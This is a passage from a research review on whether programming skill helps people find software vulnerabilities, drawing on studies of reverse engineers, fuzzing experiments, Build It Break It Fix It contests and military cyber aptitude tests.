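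Hackers and testers still got different results, mainly because hackers had experience with a wider range of vulnerabilities. They gained it through their jobs, conversations with other hackers, published reports of other people's finds, and capture-the-flag contests, where players break into prepared systems to retrieve hidden strings. Testers mostly worked on one program and read reports about it. Any hacking exercises they did were small and run inside the company.

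The variety of flaws people encounter may help explain why years of experience predicted so little in the experiments on developers. A developer who spends ten years on one payroll program might see the same three kinds of flaw repeatedly, while a hacker might see thirty kinds in two years. But interviews cannot show that breadth causes success. People who are good at finding flaws may seek out more programs to attack, and testers have less time to look for vulnerabilities because they also have to check that ordinary features work.

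Finders who had no experience to direct them relied on "stumbling across vulnerabilities incidentally", or on curiosity, creativity and plenty of time.

### Reading a program without its source

Companies often sell a program only as a binary, a file of machine instructions without the source code the programmers wrote. Working out what such a program does is called reverse engineering. A disassembler turns the instructions into assembly language, which people can read slowly, and a decompiler produces an approximation of the original source code.

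Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, asked 16 reverse engineers to replay a recent job while an interviewer watched and asked questions. All had at least three years' experience. Most looked for vulnerabilities, and the others analysed malware.

The participants began by getting an overview of the program. Fifteen of the 16 listed the pieces of text in it and the system functions it calls, and seven ran it to see what it did. One participant saw a pop-up saying he had only the free version. He searched the binary for the pop-up's words, because the code that checks for a licence was probably near them.

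Next, they scanned the parts that looked promising, without reading every line. One vulnerability finder saw that a program reserved some memory, called a function, and then read the memory. If any route through the function left the memory unwritten, the program would read whatever was already there. He followed four routes backwards from the end of the function. Two wrote to the memory, and the other two returned −1, which made the main program stop before the read. This ruled out a vulnerability, so he could move on.

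When they had a precise question, they experimented. Thirteen ran the program under controlled conditions, mostly in a debugger, which can pause a program and show the contents of its memory. Nine sometimes read line by line when the code was short or hard to run, but the interviewer never saw anyone read more than 50 lines that way. They then went back to scanning with new questions based on the answers.

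Experience affected most of these decisions. Fourteen participants used it to decide where to look, and fifteen recognised what code did, or how it might be vulnerable, because it resembled something they had seen before. One had a short list of things that go wrong in iPhone apps and worked through it. When participants couldn't tell from experience where to look, they used crude rules, such as starting with the largest function.

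This fits a theory by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that expert firefighters and military officers rarely compared options at length. They recognised a situation as similar to an earlier one and acted on that. If vulnerability finders do the same, programming should help them to the extent that it has exposed them to the same patterns, much as Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would predict.

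The malware analysts and the vulnerability finders followed the same process, but the vulnerability finders looked at functions that manage memory and the malware analysts at functions that use the network. Testers and hackers likewise shared a method but differed in what they knew to look for. Votipka and colleagues observed only experienced people, so they could not tell whether novices would work differently or whether decisions based on experience were better.

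### How ordinary developers read code

*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports estimates that developers spend roughly 52 to 70 per cent of software maintenance time understanding code. They guess what a piece of code does, look for evidence, and revise the guess. They rely on familiar patterns, which researchers call beacons, to recognise the purpose of code at a glance. For example, swapping two neighbouring values inside a loop suggests sorting.

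Top-down comprehension means starting with guesses about the code and working down to the details, while bottom-up comprehension means building up meaning line by line. Novices tend to read bottom-up and experienced developers top-down, though developers switch between the two depending on the task. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) describes research in which experts seemed to rely on beacons and novices did not.

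The reverse engineers behaved much like experienced developers. They guessed, looked for beacons, traced how data moved through the program, and ran it to test their guesses. Votipka and colleagues found three differences:

- Developers usually know where to start, because they have a particular bug to fix or feature to change. They can also consult documentation and colleagues. Reverse engineers have to find their own starting point, so they need the overview.
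- Reverse engineers use more kinds of beacon. Binaries often lack the names that programmers gave to variables, and developers struggle when such names are missing. Reverse engineers make do with the shape of loops and branches, or with the traces that a compiler (the tool that translates source code into instructions) leaves behind.
- Some reverse engineers compare the program with another implementation. One suspected that a piece of malware used a known encryption method, so he ran a public version of the method and the malware on the same file of zeros to see whether the outputs matched.

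Two of these differences come from missing information rather than from security itself. A developer who inherits an undocumented program from a bankrupt supplier has a similar problem. Finders who have the source code, as with open-source software, need much less of the special skill in reading binaries.

### Novices and experts on the same programs

Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022), in *RE-Mind*, followed up with a larger, more controlled experiment. They recruited students from reverse-engineering courses at three universities and players from leading capture-the-flag teams, and 72 people finished. Each had to work out what input would make two small programs print a success message. One was a server that printed the message when a third client connected. The other accepted a list of numbers and printed the message if the user asked it to check the order and the list was sorted and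 had at least four numbers. Both contained functions irrelevant to the answer.

Participants saw only assembly language, with no decompiler or debugger. The website blurred everything except the basic block (a run of instructions with no branches) under the mouse, so Mantovani and colleagues could record which blocks each person read and for how long.

The 33 participants classed as experts took 92 minutes on average for the two programs, and the 39 classed as novices took 340. This comparison is partly circular, because anyone who finished at least as fast as the slowest regular reverse engineer counted as an expert. How often participants said they did reverse engineering is a better guide. Those who said never took 301 minutes on average, those who said sometimes took 233, and those who said often took 86. Three people who did it regularly took 40, though they may have had more talent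 to begin with.

Experts were faster partly because they read less. The two programs together had 155 blocks, of which 94 mattered for the solution. The median expert left 24 blocks unopened and the median novice left six. Experts also looked at 22 per cent of blocks only once and for less than two seconds, compared with 7 per cent for novices. Including repeat visits, novices made 4,326 block visits on average and experts made 1,368.

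Reading speed also mattered. In the second program, experts and novices spent about the same share of their time on irrelevant functions (8.3 and 8.6 per cent respectively) because novices were so slow on the difficult parts. Uncommon instructions and code that handled data structures in memory delayed novices more than experts, even in blocks of only three instructions. Novices took almost five times as long as experts to understand a function that only checked whether its input was a number. Programmers often write such checks but may not recognise them in assembly language.

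The order in which people explored the program mattered much less. Four novices on the first program and eight on the second went through the functions one after another, which no expert did. Otherwise, both groups mostly started at the beginning of the program and followed its control flow. None of the exploration strategies made a statistically significant difference to the time taken. Studies of source code offer no clearer guidance. *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024) describes a debugging experiment by Vessey in which novices sometimes went deep into one part before surveying the rest and experts did not. On the second program in *RE-Mind*, however, six experts mainly went deep first, compared with only one novice.

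Findings about the initial overview also differ. In experiments with source code, programmers went through 70 per cent of the code in the first 30 per cent of their time, so an overview may be less specific to reverse engineering than Votipka and colleagues thought. Only 36 per cent of the experts in *RE-Mind* did this, compared with 69 per cent of the novices. The blurred screen may have discouraged quick glances, and a program with fewer than a hundred blocks hardly needs an overview. Mantovani and colleagues expect overviews to be more common with larger programs.

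Everyone in the novice group had taken a course in reverse engineering, so the experiment shows how much practice helps after training, but not whether programming skill helps people without that training. Mantovani and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Sutherland and others, which found that people with more education and technical knowledge were better at reverse engineering simple binaries. This is some evidence that programming skill transfers, although technical knowledge covers more than programming.

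### One program or a thousand

Finders also have to choose which program to attack. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, 2020) describes a habit among hackers of picking one program and working on it for a long time without any sign that the work will succeed. The paper calls this depth-first search. Its alternative is breadth-first search, in which hackers do a little work on many programs, let automatic tools run, and return only to the promising ones.

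The tools were mostly fuzzers, which run a program repeatedly on altered inputs and record the crashes. A fuzzer often needs a harness, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the part of the program under test. Writing harnesses is ordinary programming, but deciding what to test is not.

Twelve members of US Cyber Command took part, in two teams of six with a similar spread of experience. After a day of lessons and tests, each team spent four working days on the depth-first method and four on the breadth-first method, in opposite orders. The software was a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. In the depth-first week, each team had two programs to attack, both of which accept network connections by default. In the breadth-first week, it could choose among about a thousand others. Afterwards, the researchers ran every harness three times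 for 24 hours and counted the distinct bugs.

| Team and method | Harnesses | Bugs, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first | 8 | 2.7 |
| Team A, breadth-first | 42 | 31.3 |
| Team B, breadth-first | 61 | 43.7 |
| Team B, depth-first | 12 | 4.0 |

Both teams found more than ten times as many bugs with breadth-first search. They wrote about five times as many harnesses, and each harness found about twice as many bugs, probably because people could choose easy programs.

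The size of the gap is better evidence than the p-values, which are weaker than they look. Nosco and colleagues report p-values of 0.038 and 0.032 for the two teams separately, which miss their own threshold of 0.020, and 0.002 for both together. These values come from treating each run of the fuzzer as a separate observation, so they account for chance in the fuzzing but not for differences between people, and the experiment had only two teams.

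One objection is that a thousand programs contain more bugs than two. Nosco and colleagues agree and say this is the point, because a real team can also choose which programs to examine. I think this is right for bounty hunters, but not for a company that has to protect one particular program.

They express the choice of target as a formula:

P = (L × V) − (T × S),

where P is the expected profit, L the likelihood of success, V the value of a find, T the time needed and S the skill required. To see how it works, treat S as an hourly wage and suppose that a find is worth $5,000. An expert on $100 an hour who spends 40 hours on a hard program with a 5 per cent chance of success loses $3,750 on average. A beginner on $30 who spends two hours on an easy one with a 20 per cent chance gains $940. (These numbers are invented.) The difficult term is L. Nobody knows it in advance, and an experienced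 finder presumably guesses it better.

### What less skilled finders can do

Of the 15 people who applied for the experiment, eight had less than a year of hacking experience. All twelve participants said they had found at least one bug, and all thought breadth-first search was easier for a novice to contribute to. In the depth-first weeks, novices found useful information online early on, then contributed much less because the remaining work was too hard for them.

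These people were new to hacking, but the recruitment pamphlet asked for applicants who could use Linux and read and modify C programs, and everyone in the pool had some grasp of security principles. With that background, a short course on a fuzzer and experienced colleagues nearby, they could get useful results within days. There was no comparison group of people who could not program, so it is impossible to tell how much their programming skill contributed.

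The researchers counted crashes rather than vulnerabilities, and many crashes are useless to an attacker. They report that only breadth-first search found the often dangerous flaws that let a program write outside its allotted memory, but they did not rate each bug's severity or ask anyone to build exploits.

The participants all said they had learned something. They also took a one-hour practical test before the experiment, in the middle and at the end, each time with five new programs. The differences between their scores on the three tests narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0202 against a threshold of 0.020. The participants may have learned something over the two weeks, or the tests may have differed in difficulty.

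Nosco and colleagues think their method also helps people learn. A novice who gets stuck writes down the obstacle and moves on, a more skilled colleague solves it, and the novice can read the solution. When they paired novices with experts directly, the experts often spent more time teaching than hacking. Mantovani and colleagues suggest that students practise on a few basic blocks at a time to memorise common patterns, instead of the usual approach of solving complete puzzles of increasing difficulty. Neither group tested its idea against the alternative.

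### Which parts of the work programmers already practise

Much of the work is reading, building and testing software. Eight of the 16 reverse engineers sometimes rewrote a piece of the program in an ordinary programming language to check their understanding. Another used his knowledge of what normal code looks like to catch his decompiler's errors. If the decompiler showed an infinite loop, he suspected a decompiler error, because "in programming, no one does anything all that odd".

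Software engineering skill also accounts for much of the difference between the skill levels that Nosco and colleagues describe. Their "apprentice" can run a fuzzer but has little experience changing software or working with the systems that build it. A "journeyman" can alter a program so the fuzzer works on it, for instance by removing a checksum test that rejects altered inputs. A "master" can write new tools. A good developer with no security experience might quickly overtake an apprentice at these tasks, although nobody has tested this.

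Programmers know some, but not all, of the kinds of vulnerability that professional vulnerability finders know. Many C programmers know that the function `strcpy` is dangerous because it copies text until it reaches a zero byte, without checking that the destination has room. Fewer would recognize the risk that one reverse engineer saw in a function whose name suggested that it handled messages between processes on a router. He realized that any process able to send such a message could attack the program. Nothing in the code was obviously wrong, and a developer could have read it as routine.

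Some programmers know much more than others about what the processor, memory and operating system do when a program runs. One vulnerability finder could skip the opening instructions of a function because he knew they only saved values, and he knew from the source code of the FreeBSD operating system which argument an attacker could control. People who write operating systems or compilers use such knowledge every week, while someone who builds websites may never need it. "Programming skill" is therefore too broad a category to predict ability in this part of the work. A web developer's skill may transfer well to attacks on websites and badly to attacks on router software.

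Building exploits is further from ordinary programming. Even if a finder can make a program jump to an address of her choice, many systems now load programs at random addresses, so she first needs a way to make the program reveal one. A finder in the observational study checked for this defence at the start because finding out about it late had wasted his time in the past. A developer has no reason to practise chaining flaws like this, and may know the defence only as a compiler setting. None of these three studies measured how well anyone builds exploits, so the view that programming skill transfers least to this task is based on what the task involves, not on results.

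Choosing a target has no close equivalent in a developer's job either, since the employer usually chooses the program. But breadth-first search made the choice matter less, because a novice could abandon a bad target after two hours.

Programming helps with some parts of searching for vulnerabilities more than others, so the guess that it helps least with searching needs some refinement. Searching includes a lot of building and reading, which programmers practise daily, but it also requires judgements about where to look that they don't get to practise in the same way. Automatic tools can make up for some of the missing judgement by testing many places with little effort, but someone still has to decide whether a crash is worth pursuing.

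### Working with AI assistants

AI assistants may change which of these skills matter. Reverse engineers put a lot of effort into making code readable. Fourteen of the 16 renamed variables as they worked out what each one was for, and fourteen took notes. A language model can suggest names and summarise functions, so it could do some of this work for them.

Researchers have started to test whether language models help people with reverse engineering. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) lists a study by Basque and colleagues, who surveyed 153 people online about reverse engineering and built a language model into a decompiler for two contest-style challenges. *REx86* (2025) describes a trial in which 63 students from a university course on reverse engineering malware analysed an invented program that planted evidence against whoever ran it. The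 trial compared a specially trained model, a general model and no model.

The researchers chose the target in both designs, so the experiments don't test target selection, which made a large difference to the teams at Cyber Command. The students in the *REx86* trial were also already learning reverse engineering. To find out whether an assistant lets programmers skip that training, researchers would need to give the same assistant to developers who have never studied reverse engineering.

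## Whether good builders make good breakers

The Build It, Break It, Fix It contests test transfer more directly than the studies of professional vulnerability finders, because the same teams wrote software and then attacked other teams' software. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) analysed three of these contests, held in 2015 and 2016 with 156 teams in all. Teams that had built a working program found more security bugs in other teams' programs than teams that had not, but it is much less clear that programming skill caused the difference.

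### How the contests worked

Each contest had three phases of about two weeks each. In the build phase, teams wrote a program to a published specification in any language. A program qualified if it passed all the required correctness tests and its code was not deliberately hard to read. In the break phase, teams downloaded the source code of every qualifying program and looked for defects. To claim a defect, a team submitted a test case, which the organisers' system checked automatically, usually by comparing the program's behaviour with that of a correct version. In the fix phase, builders repaired their programs, and all reports resolved by a single repair counted as one defect.

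| Contest | What teams built | What attackers could do | Breaking teams | Of these, qualified as builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure log (spring 2015) | A record of who enters and leaves the rooms of an art gallery | Read and alter the log file, without the secret token that protects it | 65 | 58 |
| Cash machine (autumn 2015) | A cash machine and a bank that exchange messages | Intercept, change and repeat the messages | 43 | 35 |
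| Database (autumn 2016) | A server where users store data and grant each other access | Send commands to the server | 33 | 22 |

Builders earned 50 points for each required test and up to 50 for each performance test, with full marks for the best program and none for the worst. They lost 25 points for each ordinary bug that breakers found, 50 for a crash caused by unsafe use of memory, and 100 for an exploit or other security failure. Breakers gained the same amounts. Teams that found the same defect shared the points, which gave breakers a reason to look for flaws that others would miss. Builders and breakers competed for separate prizes.

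Some of the attacks were quite sophisticated. One cash-machine program encrypted its messages without adding anything random to them, so an eavesdropper could always tell a refused withdrawal from a successful one. The breakers tried withdrawals of different sizes to narrow down the customer's balance. By halving the possible range each time, they could find a balance between 0 and 1,000 dollars to the nearest dollar in ten tries. Breaking in this contest therefore required some programming, because to carry out an attack like this a team had to write a program that sat between the cash machine and the bank, starting from a simple one that the organisers supplied.

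### What the breaking teams found

Parker and colleagues modelled the number of security bugs that each of the 141 breaking teams found. The model adds up a few terms:

bugs = baseline + 9.6 (if database) + 3.7 (if cash machine) + 1.2 × members + 4.0 (if qualified builder).

A team that had qualified as a builder would on average find about four more security bugs than a team of the same size in the same contest that had not (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 7.92, p = 0.045). Each extra member went with about 1.2 more bugs, probably because a team can easily divide up the work of reading code. Qualifying as a builder therefore went with about the same increase as 3.4 extra members (4.03 / 1.20). The average breaking team had 2.7 members, so a team of that size that had not qualified would have had to more than double in size to find as many bugs.

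That comparison makes the builder effect look more certain than it is. Even if the figure of 1.2 per member is exactly right, the interval for builders corresponds to between 0.1 and 6.6 extra members. If the true effect is four bugs, a repeat of the contests with the same number of teams would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

The model explains 20 per cent of the variance in the number of bugs found, and much of that comes from differences between the contests. The published interval implies that builder status explains only about 3 per cent of the variation left after adjusting for contest and team size. This link is about as weak as the one between experience and safe code in the Gemini experiment, so builder status is of little use for predicting which teams will find many bugs.

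An earlier analysis found a larger effect. Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in a first paper also titled *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, covered only the log and cash-machine contests, with 108 breaking teams, and estimated that qualified builders found 5.43 more security bugs (p = 0.012). The estimate fell to 4.03 when Parker and colleagues added the database contest, which suggests a smaller effect there. The combined estimate is roughly an average of the gaps within each contest, weighted by builders × non-builders / teams. The weights are 12.8 for the two earlier contests together and 7.3 for the database contest, so the gap *b* in the database contest should satisfy

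(12.8 × 5.43 + 7.3 × *b*) / 20.1 = 4.03,

which gives about 1.6 bugs. This ignores team size and is very imprecise with 33 teams, so the true gap there could easily be four. But database teams found many more bugs in general, so a gap of 1.6 would also be a smaller one in proportion.

Parker and colleagues also modelled the teams' total breaking scores, which include ordinary bugs. Qualified builders scored 1,260 points more, but this could be chance (p = 0.119). Four extra security bugs would account for at most 400 of those points. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the builders' lead came from ordinary bugs, where it helps to know exactly what the program should do from having worked through the same specification.

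### Ability, familiarity or effort

To qualify, a team's program only had to work, so it could be slow and full of security flaws. Of the 141 breaking teams, 133 had at least started to build, and 115 of those qualified. The contests therefore allow a comparison of teams that finished a working program with teams that did not, rather than of good builders with mediocre ones. A better test would be whether, among the 115, the teams with the best programs also found the most bugs, but the models of breaking did not include building scores.

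Of the 26 teams that had not qualified, 18 had tried to build and 8 had not. Parker and colleagues point out that if the 18 failed because they were weaker programmers, the result would suggest that programming ability correlates with success at breaking. This interpretation most favours transfer from building to breaking, and it may be partly right.

Another explanation they offer is that building a system gives people insight into how similar systems can fail. Someone who has spent two weeks building the cash machine knows that the bank must reject a repeated message, because she either solved that problem or remembers skipping it. She can then check whether the other teams solved it. This is also transfer, but much narrower, and it might not help her attack a photo-sharing site.

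A later contest provides some direct evidence of this. In *Understanding the How and the Why*, Fulton, Votipka and colleagues (2022) followed 14 student teams that built and attacked smart home controllers. One team's program wrongly removed users' access rights in some cases, and a rival exploited the flaw. The team fixed its program and then began testing other programs for the same mistake, having learned the attack in a way that only a builder could, by being a victim of it.

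Effort is a third possibility. A team that ran out of time in the build phase may also have had little time for the break phase. Parker and colleagues did not measure hours worked, but the fix phase shows how much commitment varied. Builders could win back points by repairing their programs, but they fixed only 23 per cent of the accepted bug reports in the log contest and 45 per cent in the database contest. In a sample of database teams, 38 per cent fixed everything and 38 per cent fixed nothing. Many participants were taking an online course and only needed a minimum score to pass, so some may have stopped once they had it.

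Comparing the 18 teams that tried to build with the 8 that did not might help separate these explanations, since the 18 had at least become familiar with the problem. But the groups are so small, and teams varied so much, that the comparison would reliably detect only a gap of more than ten bugs. A better test would be an experiment in which organisers randomly assign half the teams to build the cash machine and half to build something unrelated, then have everyone attack cash machines. Any advantage for the first half would come from familiarity, and the organisers could estimate the effect of general programming ability by comparing strong and weak builders within the second half.

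### Experience and security courses

The final model of security bugs left out both years of programming experience and participation through the online course, whose students had completed classes in software security and cryptography. This is only weak evidence against the value of either. Parker and colleagues tried every combination of their candidate factors and kept the one with the best score on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra factor. Under that rule, a factor usually drops out if its p-value would be above about 0.16, so the model can easily miss a modest real effect. The procedure also tends to make the factors it keeps, including builder status, look stronger than they are.

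Experience may also have improved breaking indirectly, by making teams more likely to finish a program, which in turn made them better breakers. A model that already includes builder status would then show little additional effect of experience. In the model of total breaking scores, each extra year of average experience was associated with 88 more points, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). So experience may help people find bugs in general without helping them much with security bugs.

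At most 19 of the 141 breaking teams came from outside the online course, and none of those were in the log contest, so the comparison could have detected only a large benefit from the course. The outside teams were also university students, some of whom may have studied security elsewhere.

### Which programs survived

The contests give a clearer result for builders, but it concerns their programming language more than the builders themselves. Breakers found at least one security bug in 17 of the 21 programs written in C or C++. Programs in other statically typed languages, such as Java and Go, did better. These languages check what kind of data each variable holds before the program runs and, unlike C and C++, normally stop programmers from reading or overwriting the wrong part of memory. After allowing for the contest, team size and other factors, the odds that breakers found a security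 bug in programs written in these languages were about one-eleventh of the odds for C and C++ programs (odds ratio 0.089, interval 0.02 to 0.51).

Parker and colleagues describe these programs as 11 times less likely to have a flaw, which overstates the difference because the 11 refers to odds. Dividing the odds by 11 turns a 50 per cent chance into 8 per cent, but a 99 per cent chance into only 90 per cent, and nearly every program in the cash-machine contest had a flaw. In the raw counts, 81 per cent of the C and C++ programs had a security bug, compared with at least 51 per cent of those in the other statically typed languages (25 of 49).

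Most of the difference seems to come from memory errors. When Ruef and colleagues stopped counting crashes as security bugs, the choice of language no longer made a statistically significant difference. C programs were also faster and earned 112 points more in the build phase than programs in the other statically typed languages, which gave teams a reason to use C. Some of the teams that looked like the best builders before the attacks had earned their points by using a language that made their programs easier to attack.

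The final model of which programs had security bugs included neither years of programming nor the online course. Much as in the experiments on individual developers, experience was a poor predictor of secure code. However, only flaws that someone found count against a program, so the model partly measures how hard breakers looked.

Breakers exploited simple mistakes more often than flaws that came from misunderstanding security. In the contest programs that Votipka and colleagues analysed, other teams exploited 97 per cent of the simple mistakes and 71 per cent of the misunderstandings. Fulton and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with breakers exploiting 22 of 25 simple mistakes and 17 of 25 misunderstandings. They found that teams often stumbled on mistakes while testing for something else, but needed a test designed for the purpose to find a misunderstanding. This may limit how much building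 helps, because a team that misunderstood the rules when writing its own program will probably not notice when a rival has misunderstood them in the same way.

Builders were sometimes better at finding flaws than their own programs suggested. Four of the 14 teams in the smart-home contest did not test their own code thoroughly but wrote comprehensive tests when attacking other people's. Since these teams evidently knew how to test thoroughly, Fulton and colleagues attributed the lapse to lack of time and low priority.

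### Contest targets and real ones

Votipka and colleagues make a reasonable case that the contests resemble real software development. Teams competed for a first prize of $4,000, had weeks to work, chose their own tools, and had to balance security against speed and features. Most of this concerns building, and the break phase resembles real attacks much less.

The targets were small, with median lengths of about 700 to 1,500 lines depending on the problem, and breakers had the source code and the specification. They also had dozens of programs meant to do the same thing, so a team could write one attack and try it on every target. The count of security bugs includes these repeats, so the model partly measures persistence. Reuse was especially easy in the database contest. In the other two contests, a team could claim at most two security flaws of the main kinds against any one program (one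 for leaking secrets and one for altering data), so finding more flaws in the same program earned little extra credit.

Breakers only had to produce a forbidden result in the organisers' test system. They did not have to get past several defences in sequence, avoid detection or keep control of a machine afterwards. They also had little reason to pursue slow attacks, such as timing a program's responses. Of the skills that professional finders use, the contests mostly tested reading code and recognising flaws, which are the closest to programming. Programming skill should therefore transfer relatively well to breaking in these contests.

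The teams at Cyber Command relied mainly on fuzzers, but the 34 contest teams that used fuzzing or automatic analysis had no detectable advantage. Parker and colleagues think this is because these tools detect generic errors like crashes, while most of the contest flaws were in a program's design or its use of encryption. A builder's understanding of the design would help more with those flaws than with a memory error in router software.

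The contests also had few participants without security training. Most breakers had just finished the online courses, and even the students in the smart-home contest had a short introduction to security first. The teams that failed to qualify had mostly taken the same courses as the teams that succeeded. The contests are therefore evidence about what building adds for people who already know something about attacks, but not about how a strong programmer with no such training would do.

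## What hiring and training research shows

Unlike the contest organisers, armed forces often choose recruits for cyber training from people who have never studied security, including many who cannot program. They test recruits before a course and record their results at the end, so their research is better evidence of what predicts success than a comparison of job titles. Recruits who know about computers do slightly better than others of the same general ability, but it is much less clear whether the same is true of recruits who can program.

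### A test of knowledge and a test of aptitude

The US Air Force led the development of the Cyber Test, a short multiple-choice exam for people who want to enlist, which supplements the aptitude tests that all US recruits take. In *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test for Military Enlisted Technical Training*, Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues (2014) describe how the test's designers chose its content. The designers interviewed 72 military specialists about what a beginner in a cyber job should know, then asked 50 specialists to divide an imaginary test among four areas. On average, the specialists gave 29 per cent of the questions to networks, 28 per cent to using and maintaining computers, 27 per cent to security, and 15 per cent to programming and web design. They considered only 31 per cent of the programming topics basic enough for a new recruit, compared with 74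 per cent of the topics on using computers.

The version of the test in use has 29 questions and takes 15 to 20 minutes. According to Canali, Wind and Willford (2017), in *Cyber Selection Test Research Effort for U.S. Army New Accessions*, 14 per cent of the questions, or about four, cover programming and web development. Their example for this area concerns the differences between data formats, which someone could know without having written a program.

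The University of Maryland's Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment, or CATA, asks nothing about computers. According to UM Ventures' *Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment*, the university developed it with the Air Force to find people suited to training as cyber warfare operators. Waage and Morris (2015), in *Cyber Aptitude Assessment*, list the abilities it was designed to measure:

| Part of the test | Abilities |
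|---|---|
| Critical thinking | Visual and spatial memory, working out rules, complex problem-solving, spatial visualisation, attention |
| Deliberate action | Putting off a conclusion, tolerance for risk |
| Real-time action | Speed, recognising patterns, resisting interference |
| Proactive thinking | Modelling what a program will do, creativity |
| Reactive thinking | Noticing anomalies, staying vigilant |

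The designers assumed that every cyber job needs critical thinking but that jobs differ in the other abilities they need. Defending a network, for example, requires fast reactions, software development requires slow thinking ahead, and attacking falls into a different category from both. If the model is right, good developers and good attackers share critical thinking but differ in at least one other ability, so programming talent would be a useful but incomplete sign of hacking talent.

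There is little public evidence on whether CATA works. A university start-up launched it commercially in 2021, according to the University of Maryland's *New Cybersecurity Aptitude Assessment Arises from Research* (2021). *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022), a Swedish study that also reviewed four existing tests, reported that only the Cyber Test had public results showing that it predicted performance on cyber-related tasks. For CATA, it mentioned data that partly support the division of jobs and some validation work that needed further review.

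### How well scores predict course results

Researchers gave the Cyber Test to 1,127 trainees at the start of eight Air Force and Navy courses, on subjects from satellite communications to network intelligence, and compared the scores with final grades. The general ability score that the US services use for enlistment, which combines verbal and mathematical tests, had a correlation of 0.41 with grades, and the Cyber Test had a correlation of 0.37. Together, the two scores had a correlation of about 0.46.

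These figures understate how well the tests would work on everyone who applies. The trainees had already passed the general test, so their scores varied less than applicants' scores do, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation smaller. Researchers can correct for this. For a single test, the usual formula is

r′ = *r* · *u* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)),

where *r* is the correlation among trainees, *r′* is the estimate for all applicants, and *u* is how many times more widely scores vary among applicants than among trainees. Trippe and colleagues used a more elaborate version that handles several tests at once. It raised the correlation for general ability to 0.73 and the one for the Cyber Test to 0.64. In the simple formula, going from 0.41 to 0.73 takes a *u* of about 2.4, so the corrected figures depend heavily on the assumption that the same relationship holds for people far below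 the level of anyone on the courses.

After the correction, adding the Cyber Test to the general score raised the correlation by only 0.022, to about 0.75. If the services ranked all applicants and trained the top fifth, the average grade of those chosen would be about 1.02 standard deviations above the average applicant's using the general score alone (1.4 × 0.73), and 1.05 using both. Trippe and colleagues reply that gains of 0.02 can be worthwhile in a programme that selects thousands of people. They also consider their estimate conservative, because the services use the general score as a pass mark and not to rank people.

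Since June 2014, the Air Force has used the Cyber Test to admit people who narrowly miss the usual requirement for cyber jobs. Applicants up to five percentile points below the cut-off can qualify if they score at least 60 on the test.

The test did somewhat better on a revised Navy course for 118 cryptologic technicians who work on networks. Adding the Cyber Test to general ability raised the uncorrected correlation with grades from 0.40 to 0.52. Forty-two of the trainees failed to graduate, and the test also helped predict who would graduate. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers added the test to general ability or to one of the Navy's two entry formulas, but not to the other. On the Air Force's network intelligence course, the test's correlation with grades was only 0.15 among 79 trainees, which could be chance. It predicted grades better in ground radio communication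 (0.43).

The Cyber Test partly measures qualities that have little to do with computers. In the Army results that Canali and colleagues present, its scores correlated at 0.41 with final course grades, 0.33 with performance ratings, and 0.36 with an end-of-training test of basic soldiering ("warrior tasks and battle drills"). Computer knowledge should not help with basic soldiering, so the test probably predicts it because people who score well tend to be quick learners, or diligent. The Army correlations do not separate these qualities from computer knowledge.

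Sweden's test for conscripts is longer and harder than the American test. It takes three hours and covers computers, security, networks, operating systems, programming and web technology, along with reasoning, mathematics, analytic ability and finding errors. In the first group to finish the year's training, the general enrolment test alone explained 20 per cent of the variation in course scores, and the two tests together explained 34 per cent. This raised the correlation with course scores from 0.45 to 0.58, several times the gain from the American test.

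But only 27 people finished the training. In a sample of that size, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.79. That interval does not allow for the correction for narrow range, which the Swedish researchers also made. Some course assignments were group work, which may have distorted individual scores. The paper also makes the American test look better than it was, because it quotes the uncorrected gain of 0.05 alongside the corrected correlation of 0.73.

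Validating an aptitude test can also be close to circular. The training company SANS sells a test in which half the questions measure aptitude and half measure existing skills. Waage and Morris report that higher scores on it correlated with higher scores on a SANS certification exam, in Army groups of fewer than 20 and about 40 people. They point out that it is unclear whether the SANS exams measure aptitude or knowledge. If the exams mostly measure knowledge, the result may only show that people who already know the material do well when the same company tests them on it again.

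### Whether programming background predicts success

None of these results isolates programming. The Swedish figures are for the whole test, and the American researchers report how well the Cyber Test as a whole predicts grades, with no separate figure for its programming questions. Four questions would also be too few to measure programming knowledge. If the full 29 questions had a reliability of 0.75, which is within the range the designers found for their pilot versions, a score based on four of them would have a reliability of about 0.3, and most of the differences between people's scores would be noise.

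The designers also asked trainees about their past experience with computers. In the pilot version, this included setting up networks, repairing hardware and using programming languages. The answers correlated at 0.19 with grades, and adding them to general ability improved the prediction by less than 0.01. Self-reported experience was also a poor predictor in most of the experiments on developers. The designers later dropped these questions, partly because applicants who badly want a job may exaggerate.

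Prior knowledge seemed to help in the Air Force's course for cyber operators. In *What makes Air Force cyber warfare training hard?*, Saner, Bloomfield and Campbell found that the parts on the Windows and Linux operating systems were the most difficult. Trainees with higher scores in electronics, science and mathematics got better grades in those parts, and trainees with higher scores on a combination of mechanics, science and car repair were less likely to need remedial lessons. Saner and colleagues treat both combinations as signs of earlier experience with the course material and recommend selecting for knowledge as well as ability. But neither combination includes a programming question, and the one with mathematics also measures general ability. Verbal and mathematical scores predicted who would finish, but 92 per cent of trainees did, so there were few failures to explain.

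The most direct evidence on programming is about what people know about security before any training. *Cyber knowledge is here, but not evenly distributed* summarises a University of Maryland survey of students and local residents. The best predictors of cybersecurity knowledge were a background in computer science, identifying as a gamer, and general academic ability, but the summary gives no figures for how strong these relationships were. A background in computer science usually includes programming, so people who have learned to program probably know more about security than people who have not, though this does not mean they can find a vulnerability.

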